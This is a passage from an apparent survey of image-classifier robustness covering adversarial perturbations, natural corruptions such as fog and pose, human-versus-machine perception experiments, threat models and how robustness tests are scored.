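But a network that resists small changes to clean pictures is not always more accurate in noise. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network resisted small pixel changes but was only 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to turn each grey value into black or white. This removes small changes completely, but a larger one can turn a black pixel white, so the network's response is far from linear.

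The calculation estimates how close an error is likely to be, but it doesn't show which wrong label the error has or why another network would make the same mistake. The distance is the same whichever direction a flat boundary faces. So even if the calculation explains why perturbations are small, the class information in them needs a separate explanation.

### Why the calculation does not extend to fog or pose

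The formula depends on noise that is equally likely to move a picture in any direction. Fog moves pictures along only a few related directions, and turning an object varies only three angles. An error on a foggy picture therefore doesn't imply that there is another error much closer to the original.

Corruptions can also move a photograph much further than adversarial perturbations do. Halving the contrast of a 224 by 224 colour photograph whose values have a standard deviation of 0.25 moves it by 0.125 × 388, or about 48 in L2. Adversarial training that increases the distance to the nearest error from 0.2 to 2 guarantees nothing at a distance of 48. The training may still improve or worsen the network's behaviour there, and on CIFAR-10 it made the behaviour worse.

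This matters for rare failures too. Suppose one noisy picture in 100,000 causes an error. A test with 50,000 pictures has only a 39% chance of containing at least one such error. If the boundary is flat and σ = 0.1, we can still calculate from this error rate that the nearest error is only 0.43 away, so an attacker could find one easily. For fog, pose or lighting, no such formula connects a rare failure to something easier to measure. A model can score well on a collection of foggy photographs and still fail completely in some unusual kind of fog that none of them shows.

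### Training on learned models of natural variation

If pixel perturbations are the wrong changes to train on, one could search over more realistic ones. Nobody has an exact formula for how snow or a different camera changes a photograph, so Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses a second neural network to learn these changes from examples.

Let *G*(*x*, δ) be a network that turns a picture *x* into the same scene under another condition, such as snow. Here δ is not a list of pixel changes but a setting that controls the result, for example how much snow there is. The classifier then trains on

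$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(\theta,\,G(x,\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, except that the search is over the settings of *G*. A simpler method is to choose the settings at random, which trains for average-case rather than worst-case accuracy.

For traffic signs, the procedure might run as follows.

1. Collect photographs of signs in clear weather and in snow. They need not show the same signs.
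2. Train *G* to convert clear pictures into snowy ones.
3. For each training picture, try several settings of *G* and keep the snowy version with the highest loss.
4. Train the classifier on that version with its correct label.

Robey also tests whether a model of variation, *G*, learned on one dataset works on another, and trains such models on tissue slides and satellite images. *G* could in principle learn how fog covers a scene, whereas the noise that Yin and colleagues matched to fog reproduces only the strength of each frequency.

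The method is limited by the quality of *G*. If the examples contain only light snow, the search may never produce a blizzard, and if *G* blurs the number on a speed-limit sign, the classifier trains on an image that no longer matches its label. The method also needs examples of the condition in advance, so it can't prepare a classifier for a change that nobody thought to collect examples of.

### When the test is already in the training data

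ImageNet-C was meant to test models trained on clean photographs. CLIP and many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where blur, noise, snow and JPEG compression are common. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model's training data included similar pictures.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a large public collection of web pictures. To replace those corruptions, they designed six distortions that should be very rare online. One replaces parts of the picture with small tiles of matching average colour, making a mosaic. The others break the picture into bent vertical lines, shift parts of it like a digital glitch, cover it with geometric shapes or small picture patches, or lighten and darken it in a chequerboard pattern.

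They applied these to ImageNet pictures grouped into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. The table shows accuracy averaged over five strengths.

| Model | All distortions | Mosaic | Chequerboard | Picture patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (large vision transformer) | 67.5% | 48.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| ViT-L (CLIP, then trained on ImageNet) | 57.8% | 52.6% | 98.6% | 22.4% |
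| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 84.4% | 38.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 23.4% | 7.0% |

Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even so, the large vision transformers do far better than ResNet-50 on distortions they have probably never seen, so familiarity with the corruptions can't explain all of their progress on older tests.

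It is harder to establish how unfamiliar the distortions are. Li and colleagues compared pictures using the features of a CLIP model and found that LAION-C pictures differ more from web pictures than ImageNet-C pictures do. They also treat the lower scores as evidence of unfamiliarity, but a test can be hard for other reasons. At the highest strength, the patches cover about 92% of the object, which would make recognition difficult even for a model that had seen thousands of such pictures.

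Li and colleagues further trained a large vision transformer on ImageNet pictures with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. They did this to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified. The result also means that a developer who happened to train on a test's corruptions could gain about 40 points without making the model any better at handling new ones.

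LAION-C's distortions are new, but a model may have seen the original photographs during training. They come from ImageNet's validation set, which has been public for years, and web-scale training data may contain copies. The same problem affects any collection that stays online long enough. A newly taken set of private photographs would avoid it, but other researchers couldn't check the results.

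The scores also don't show what information the models use. Li and colleagues suspect that some models classify heavily covered pictures from scraps of background, but they did not test this. They also gave up realism to make the distortions rare. No ordinary camera produces a mosaic of other photographs, so LAION-C is a better test of how models handle surprising input than of how they will perform in bad weather.

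### Foundation models under everyday edits

Common corruptions still cause errors in models trained on very large collections. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six CLIP and DINOv2 models under nine changes, including compression, blur, fog and frost. These models turn each picture into a vector that other programs can use to classify the picture or estimate depth. Liu and colleagues measured how far the vectors spread as a change varied in strength, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all.

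They also measured ImageNet classification with two of the models. CLIP chose among text labels without further training, while DINOv2 had a simple classifier on top, trained on labelled pictures.

| Change | CLIP (68.4% on originals) | DINOv2 (86.6% on originals) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | −1.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Fog | −2.4 | −0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 | −2.0 |
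| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | −9.4 | −3.7 |

DINOv2 lost less accuracy than CLIP under every change, but the two classifiers differ in more than the model, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models. Liu and colleagues compared the vectors of a CLIP model and a DINOv2 model of equal size, and neither model's vectors were steadier under every change. Compression moved CLIP's vectors about twice as far as DINOv2's, while defocus blur moved DINOv2's farther. Among the CLIP models, vision transformers were steadier than ResNets, but larger models were generally less steady. Among the DINOv2 models, larger ones were steadier.

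Accuracy was lower for pictures whose vectors spread more, and the relationship was nearly linear. The spread can therefore help predict errors without labels, but it doesn't show what causes them. Further training rewarded CLIP for giving JPEG-compressed and uncompressed pictures similar vectors. This reduced the spread under compression and barely changed accuracy on the original pictures.

These losses are small compared with those a computed perturbation can cause. The largest average loss on ImageNet in this study was 9.4 points from an accuracy of 68.4%, or about a seventh of CLIP's correct answers. The universal perturbation of Huang and colleagues removed about three quarters of the accuracy of other CLIP models. The two studies used different models and pictures, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

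## Comparisons with human observers

Every error rate given so far assumes that the original label is still correct for the altered picture. Pixel measurements can't show whether it is, so researchers rely on what people see. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues explicitly count an altered picture as misclassified if the answer differs from the label people gave the clean original. They assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the true class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) questions this assumption even for perturbations of 8/255.

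Turning an object doesn't change what it is, but the picture may no longer show enough of the object for anyone to identify it. If nobody can recognise a corkscrew that points straight at the camera, a network's failure to recognise it should hardly count as a mistake.

Elsayed and colleagues let people with unlimited time set the standard, then test people who see the picture only briefly. Without this separation, it would seem impossible for a perturbation to fool people if human judgement fixes the right answer.

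### Brief glimpses of perturbed pictures

Elsayed and colleagues computed each perturbation on ten ImageNet networks at once, so that it would transfer well. They also added a filter in front of the networks to blur each picture towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, four times the usual limit, so people could notice them. Each of the 38 participants classified pictures from one or more pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

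1. A cross in the middle of the screen showed the participant where to look.
2. The picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions.
3. Ten random black and white patterns followed, for 20 milliseconds each. Such a mask interrupts the brain's processing of the picture.
4. The participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", within about two and a half seconds.

Some pictures were clean, some had a perturbation towards the other class of the pair, and some had the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. On two networks not used in the attack, the upright perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89% of pictures, and the upside-down ones on at most 1.5%.

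People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated the average increase at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Accuracy was lower with the upright version in only 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person's results on one pair of classes.

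A perturbation might raise the error rate just by degrading the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues added trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they perturbed a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and offered only "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target class significantly more than half the time. This is better evidence than a higher error rate that the perturbation carries class information, because just degrading a picture of an aeroplane shouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat.

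Spoiling may still explain part of the higher error rate. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the upside-down one. Perturbations of this size therefore sometimes mislead people, whose judgments are supposed to set the standard.

### Smaller perturbations without a time limit

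Veerabadran and colleagues also ran new experiments with perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Participants saw two versions of one picture side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the version that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so participants couldn't base their choice on which object was shown. About 390 people took part in each experiment.

| The two versions | Average shift from 50% towards the networks' choice (95% interval) | Another possible explanation |
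|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | 3 to 5 points | One version may look sharper |
| An object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points | One version may look more distorted |
| An object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | People may interpret an odd question differently |

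In the third experiment, people were asked, for example, which of two versions of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. This is the most convincing of the three designs. Asking about trucks instead of cats changed which version people chose, so a general preference for one version can't explain the result.

The effect is reliable but tiny. With perturbations of two steps, people in the third experiment agreed with the attack 52% of the time, while a network that had not been part of the attack did so 85.3% of the time. People would agree 52% of the time if the perturbation determined 4% of their choices and the rest were random. The corresponding share for the network is 71%. Each participant judged 96 test pairs, too few to reveal such a small bias in one person, since a shift of two points equals two standard errors only after about 2,500 choices.

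People were more sensitive to perturbations made with vision transformers than to those made with convolutional networks. In a direct comparison, they chose the picture perturbed with transformers between 60% and 63% of the time. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges.

These experiments are not an independent replication, because all seven researchers behind the 2018 study also worked on the later one. Other groups have tested people on more conspicuous adversarial pictures, with mixed results. Zhou and Firestone concluded in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often work out which label a network gave. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people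 and pictures. It fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of pictures, answers and attack. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Their criticism doesn't directly apply to nearly invisible perturbations, but it shows that a short list of answers can make a faint resemblance look like agreement about what the picture shows.

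### Time to recognise a turned object

Ollikka and colleagues tested 24 people on objects in unusual poses, giving them the same choice between two names as the networks. Half the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, with a flickering mask after each picture. All of them then repeated the test without a time limit, taking two seconds per picture on average.

| Observer | Upright objects | Objects in unusual poses |
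|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With enough time, people recognised turned objects as well as upright ones. At 40 milliseconds they did about as well as the networks, but this match means little by itself because Ollikka and colleagues had used pilot tests to choose exposure times that gave scores between chance and perfect. A slightly longer or shorter exposure would have given a different score. When the time was cut, people's scores fell by 29 points on turned objects and only 8 on upright ones, which is more informative than the match.

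The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage, because EfficientNet had failed on nearly half of the turned objects. But on the turned objects that EfficientNet had recognised, people with unlimited time still scored nearly 100%, while the best of the five networks scored 82%.

To compare errors, Ollikka and colleagues counted how often two observers were both right or both wrong, and corrected for chance. If the observers' accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$ and their errors are independent, they agree in this sense at a rate of

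$$c_{\exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

The error consistency is $\kappa = (c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\exp})/(1-c_{\exp})$, where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\exp}$ is the rate expected by chance. For accuracies of 70% and 67%, $c_{\exp}$ is 56.8%. An observed rate of 65% would give a consistency of 0.19, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with those of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. The poses that had fooled EfficientNet were also harder for the other networks, but not significantly harder for people. Part of this difference may be noise, because people who barely see a picture often guess, and guesses don't match anyone's errors. But guessing doesn't explain why EfficientNet's failures predicted those of other networks and not those of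 people.

Like Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to people with unlimited time, scoring 96.6% on turned objects. The other five vision-language models scored much lower, and Claude 3 Opus, at 45.8%, did worse than guessing. Ollikka and colleagues warn that the computer models of the objects were available online, so Gemini's training data may have included them. Vision-language models also receive the two possible names with the picture and may be able to check it against each name, as people can but the ordinary classifiers can't.

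### Whether newer models have closed the gap

No published study seems to have tested these pictures on models from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence comes from related tasks. Kul and Wills reported in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) that some recent models, especially vision transformers and CoCa, matched or exceeded human accuracy at naming objects in general.

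Models still do worse when they have to relate one view to another. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether they could recognise a scene after the viewpoint had moved by at least 45 degrees. None of 14 open-weight models scored above 31%, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 15% to 75% as the scenes grew larger, although it identified every scene from the original viewpoint. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell how far a picture had been rotated. Most recognised upright and upside-down pictures but had trouble telling a clockwise quarter turn from an anticlockwise one.

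*GestaltBench* (2026) contains pictures that viewers can recognise only by combining local cues into a whole. On one set of 60 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 18.3% and the best of three models 30.0%, compared with 66.7% for people. Only two people answered that set, so the human figure is rough, but the gap is large. None of these three tests measures how well a model recognises rotated objects, so a model could fail all of them and still recognise a chair on its side.

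### Robust networks and human judgement

Adversarially trained networks ignore many of the faint patterns that mislead ordinary ones, so we might expect their judgements to be closer to ours. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four such networks. They used an image generator to search for pictures that one network confidently labelled, say, "lion" and another confidently labelled "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The pictures had no pixel budget because they were not altered copies of photographs.

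Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made so that it and another network gave opposite answers. The other viewers' majority choice predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Exactly one network in each pair agreed with each person, so the average over all four networks had to be close to 50%, however well any one of them matched human judgement. A single network could still have scored much higher. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues shows that one with human-like judgement would have scored about 86%, and none came near that.

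Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer comparison because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people significantly more often than the less robust ones. Resistance to small perturbations of photographs therefore doesn't give a network human-like boundaries between classes, at least on artificial pictures of this kind.

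### Shared features and extra processing

Given time, people name rotated objects almost perfectly. Pixel perturbations sway their choices slightly when the object in the picture doesn't determine the answer. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify a single perturbed picture, participants made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps.

The slight bias suggests that perturbations which transfer between networks contain something that people also detect. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to subtle statistical regularities in natural photographs that both people and networks are sensitive to. Perturbations from convolutional networks and from transformers both influenced people, so the bias is unlikely to result from one architecture's resemblance to the brain. But the bias doesn't show that people use non-robust features. An attack can also slightly strengthen robust features,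 as Goh found for perturbation learning, and people may be responding to those faint changes in visible shapes.

The results on pose suggest that people need further processing to recognise a turned object. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that signals travel mostly one way through the visual system for about the first 80 milliseconds, before later stages start sending signals back. A mask shown after 40 milliseconds would interrupt this feedback. It would also stop the brain from gathering more evidence, and this alone could explain the result.

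Feedback may not be necessary either. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn against assuming that a mechanism sufficient for a visual task is also necessary for it, and use feedback as an example. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested a network without feedback, trained on multiple views, on picking the odd object out. The later the layer at which the network settled on the right answer, the longer people took over the same problem (a correlation of 0.80). Extra layers may therefore give a network some of what people gain from extra time.

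Extra processing might also protect people from pixel perturbations, but Elsayed and colleagues point out that people may have different weaknesses, which attacks on one-way networks don't find. Nobody can check this by computing gradients through a person's brain.

The displays limit what these experiments can detect. In the 2018 study, a picture 256 pixels wide filled 14.2 degrees of the participant's view, about 18 pixels per degree. People see sharply only near the centre of their view, and 63 milliseconds is too short to look around, so they could have missed fine patterns near the picture's edges that a network receives in full. In the later experiments, people used their own screens at unknown distances. Veerabadran and colleagues allowed for this by computing perturbations that survive changes of size, angle and position, which probably favours coarser patterns than an ordinary attack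 would produce.

The two-way choice is a more serious limitation when testing whether people and networks give the same wrong label. A person who mistakes a perturbed cat for something else can answer only "dog", even if it looked more like a fox. In the pose test, a person and a network that both err must likewise give the same wrong name. Experimenters would have to let people name the object freely or choose from a long list to find out whether they see the same wrong class as a network.

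## What a robustness test should measure

People can judge whether a changed picture still fits its label. A tester also has to decide which changes to allow and how to choose among them, and these decisions can reverse the ranking of two models.

### What an attacker can do

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Most published defences against adversarial perturbations assume the same threat model, in which the attacker receives a random test picture and may change it within a norm bound. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attacks seldom fit this model. They sorted attackers by the inputs each may submit and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

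| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given picture with a change nobody can detect | No convincing case found |
| A given picture with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed off a television |
| Anything that looks normal to the people present | A disguise that must get past both a face-recognition camera and guards |
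| Anything with the required content | An advertisement sent as image spam |
| Anything at all | A fake face held up to a stolen phone |

Stop signs are the usual example in papers on small perturbations, but an attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway. An attacker who can choose the starting picture may not need to change it, since they can use any picture the model already gets wrong. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, which gives this attacker more pictures to choose from.

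Gilmer and colleagues also attacked an MNIST defence by Mądry and colleagues that nobody had yet broken within its limit of 0.3 per pixel. When they changed the background freely and left the digit readable, its accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew random lines across the pictures, which required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, agree that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a research tool. Anyone can refute the claim that a network withstands every change of up to 8/255 to a given picture by finding one that fools it, whereas a claim to withstand "realistic attacks" is too vague to refute. Tests with norm limits are also useful outside security. If a faint change that people ignore reverses a network's answer, the network has probably not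 learned the function its developers intended, even if no one would ever carry out the attack.

A search can also reveal failures that random testing would almost certainly miss, such as one in a billion cases.

Carlini and colleagues add that a model that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. This follows if the realistic attacker can do everything the pixel attacker can, but someone with a printed sticker can't set exact pixel values. Most of the attacks Kurakin and colleagues tried became weaker when the images were printed and photographed. A small-norm test is therefore good evidence about the learned function but weaker evidence about how the model will perform in the real world.

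### One hundred objects in a thousand poses

Suppose a test uses pictures of 100 objects, each in the same 1,000 poses. Model A misclassifies ten poses of every object, which makes 1,000 errors on 100,000 pictures. Its average accuracy is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0% because it misclassifies every object in at least one pose. Model B misclassifies ten objects in every pose and gets all the other pictures right. It makes 10,000 errors, and its average and worst-case accuracy are both 90%.

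Which model is better depends on who chooses the pose and how often they can try.

| Situation | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| One random pose | 99% | 90% |
| Majority answer over three random poses | 99.97% | 90% |
| No error in ten random poses | 90.4% | 90% |
| No error in 100 random poses | 36.6% | 90% |
| An attacker chooses the pose | 0% | 90% |
| An attacker chooses the object and the pose | 0% | 0% |

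A machine that sorts parts lying at random angles should use model A, especially if it can photograph each part several times. Model B is safer at a security gate where visitors decide how to hold an object up to the camera, provided they can't also choose the object. Model B's errors are also easier to manage, because once the operator knows which ten objects it fails on, staff can check those by hand.

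If attackers choose the pose for a share *p* of the pictures and the rest are random, model A's accuracy is 99% × (1 − *p*). This falls below model B's 90% once *p* exceeds 9.1%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison of three trained networks. One defended network was preferable to the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and the other defended network was never the best choice.

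Goodfellow, who co-wrote that paper, argues separately in it that the number of errors matters less for security than whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. In our example, an attacker who knows model A's ten bad poses needs only one attempt. If model A fails on the same ten poses for every object, the attacker can learn them from one object and use them on the other 99. Neither the average nor the worst-case score shows whether this is possible.

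### Allowing a few failures

Worst-case accuracy also ignores how many perturbations cause an error. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every picture. A model with this defence would still score 0%, the same as with no defence.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a measure between the average and the worst case. Let each change δ come from a stated distribution *r*, such as uniform noise within 8/255. A picture passes at tolerance ρ if the classifier gives the correct label with probability at least 1 − ρ. The score is the share of pictures that pass:

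$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=P_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(P_{\delta\sim r}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\ge 1-\rho\Big).$$

If the test varies pose instead of noise, with a tolerance of 1%, all 100 objects pass under model A and 90 pass under model B. With a tolerance of 0.5%, none pass under model A and 90 still pass under model B. A probabilistic score therefore means little without its tolerance.

The tolerance also has to suit the number of random changes the tester draws. Suppose a picture passes if the model classifies at least 99 of 100 draws correctly. A picture with a true error rate of 2%, twice the tolerance, would still pass about 40% of the time.

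Robey and colleagues also trained networks to do well on this measure by drawing random perturbations of each picture and reducing the average loss over the worst few. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a tolerance of 1%. The last column is the pass rate divided by clean accuracy, which assumes that every picture that passes was also classified correctly when clean.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 | Pass rate, all pictures | Pass rate, correctly classified pictures |
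|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% | 83.9% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% | 97.6% |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% | 94.4% |

Adversarial training scores higher than training for probabilistic robustness when a test counts only pictures that the model classified correctly before the change, but lower when it counts every picture. This appears to explain most of a disagreement in the literature. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 models on seven datasets and concluded that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for probabilistic robustness. They count only the correctly classified pictures. In their CIFAR-10 example, 98.0% of those pictures passed after adversarial training and 94.9% after training on uniform noise. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all pictures that were classified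 correctly and then passed, which is about 82% for adversarial training and 89% for uniform noise, reversing the order.

*PRBench* treats including misclassified pictures as a mistake, because a model that is consistently wrong is not robust. But the formula above requires the correct label, so it counts a picture the model consistently gets wrong as a failure. Both ways of scoring are defensible, because someone choosing a model needs the score over all pictures, while leaving out the misclassified ones measures only how stable the correct answers are.

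A classifier can withstand most random perturbations and still fail when an attacker searches for a harmful one. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation of length ε typically moves a picture only about ε/√3072, or 1.8% of ε, towards a flat boundary. To withstand 99% of such perturbations, the picture needs to be only about 4.2% of ε from the boundary. Robey and colleagues prove for a simple two-class problem that the accuracy lost by meeting any fixed tolerance above zero approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. They present this as an advantage over adversarial training, which it is for random noise. It also explains how their network could pass the test on 88.6% of pictures but have only 0.7% accuracy under attack.

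Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, connect the two kinds of training by proving a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that depends on the average loss over random perturbations. In a simplified version of the argument, a misclassified picture has a loss of at least 0.69, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half. If the average loss over random perturbations is 0.07, then at most about 10% of them can cause an error.

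One training method finds several adversarial versions of a picture and gives less weight to those with higher loss. For example, two versions with losses of 1 and 3 may receive weights of 88% and 12%, whereas ordinary adversarial training would weight them equally. The method consistently improved probabilistic robustness in experiments. Giving less weight to extreme cases makes sense if changes occur at random, but is harder to justify if an attacker will look for those cases.

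### Changes that alter the true label

All these scores rest on the assumption that every allowed change leaves the true label intact. If some don't, a model can score well by keeping the same answer when the true label changes. A classifier that labels every picture "3" is the extreme case, since no perturbation can change its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call this failure excessive invariance.

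Their less extreme example is a digit classifier that first turns every grey value black or white. This removes most small perturbations, but it can also erase a pale stroke added to turn a 1 into a 4.

One flaw can cause both kinds of error. Jacobsen and colleagues consider points in 500 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A classifier has to tell the spheres apart by a point's distance from the centre, but it ignores ten of the 500 coordinates. It still gets nearly 100% of test points right. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then wrongly assigns it to the inner sphere. An attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and add about 0.83 in an ignored coordinate. This moves the point to the outer sphere, since √(1 + 0.83²) is about 1.3, but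 the classifier's answer doesn't change. A test that checks only for changed answers would find the first error and miss the second.

To create such errors on MNIST, they ran the following procedure.

1. Take a digit, such as an 8.
2. Rotate, shift and otherwise slightly transform the training pictures of other digits, and find the one that comes closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Change the pixels of the 8 to make it look more like this 3, within the chosen limit.
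4. Ask people what digit they see.

People saw a different digit in 55% of pictures when the attack could change a few pixels by any amount (26 of 784 on average), and in 21% when it could change every pixel by up to 0.3. When people saw a different digit, networks trained to resist such perturbations agreed with them less than 58% of the time for the first attack and less than 5% for the second.

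Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, went on to test a network with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer. Within that limit, their program changed the digit that people saw in 37% of pictures, and changes made by hand did so in 88%. The network agreed with people on 60% of the pictures altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand. These figures are close to the shares of pictures whose label had not changed, 63% and 12%, as one would expect if the alterations had not affected the network's answers. The proof was valid, but the 87% would measure correct answers under every allowed change only if no such change altered the correct label.

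A smaller budget reduces this problem but can't remove it for every picture. The smallest change that turns one digit into another depends on the digit and how someone wrote it, so a single budget for all pictures may be too large for some and still exclude harmless changes to others. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues show that designing a distance formula that solves this problem is at least as hard as the classification task itself. Such a formula would place every picture closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. With one labelled example per class, we could then classify any picture by finding the nearest example.

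They used MNIST because it was the only vision task on which networks resisted large perturbations. They expect the problem to appear in photographs once models become more robust. In one example, they replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length left the bird easy to recognise. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 at every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 12.

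### Lists of natural changes

Natural changes avoid part of this problem, because turning a mug or dimming the light doesn't change what the object is. But no one can list every natural change. A test that limits rotation to 30 degrees leaves out a chair lying on its side, while a test with every rotation includes views from which people can't identify the object. Conditions such as camera height, brightness and fog can also occur together, and ten conditions with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations.

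Gilmer and colleagues note that there is no obvious function for deciding whether a change preserves a picture's content. They suggest defining several families of changes that do, and keeping some out of training. Developers can then test the finished model on the families left out, as a substitute for changes nobody has thought of. The result can be useful even if the families don't cover every possible change, but it applies only to changes like those they include.

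A held-out change stops being a fair test once developers train on it, as the LAION-C experiments of 2025 showed.

### Attacks that the developer did not expect

Held-out tests can also use computed attacks. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that most defences target perturbations measured by one kind of norm, while an attacker can also warp a picture, shift its colours or add simulated snow. They cite their earlier benchmark of defences meant to withstand several or unknown attacks, in which the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy against the attack that worked best on it. FogFool's optimised haze, from 2026, shows that new attacks can still expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

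Dai and colleagues doubt that one fixed model can withstand every future attack. They propose also measuring how quickly developers can repair a model after a new attack appears. Developers should finish the repair within a set time, and the repaired model should resist both the new attack and the old ones and remain accurate on clean pictures. This is a sensible goal for a spam filter that is updated every day. It helps less if the first successful attack does serious harm, or if the model runs on devices that nobody updates.

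### Adaptive attacks and leaderboards

A defence can also make the search for perturbations fail without removing the perturbations. If the network rounds pixel values before classifying them, for instance, its input gradient may be zero almost everywhere, which leaves projected gradient descent with no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. The tester might use a different loss, or estimate gradients by querying the model with slightly different pictures.

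According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had together shown by 2018 that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their developers had reported. Results still depend heavily on the attack. In *PRBench*, a network trained by the method of Robey and colleagues kept 33.5% accuracy against 20 steps of projected gradient descent but 0% against a 20-step attack with a different loss.

Some checks can reveal a faulty attack even if the tester doesn't know how the defence works. An attack that takes several steps should succeed at least as often as one that takes a single step. Allowing larger perturbations should never lower the success rate, and allowing very large ones should reduce accuracy to chance. Attacks that use gradients should usually beat attacks that don't, and if they lose, the gradients are probably misleading. The tester should also combine results across attacks, counting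 a picture as robust only if it withstands all of them. If two attacks each leave 60% of pictures correctly classified but fool different pictures, only 20% withstand both.

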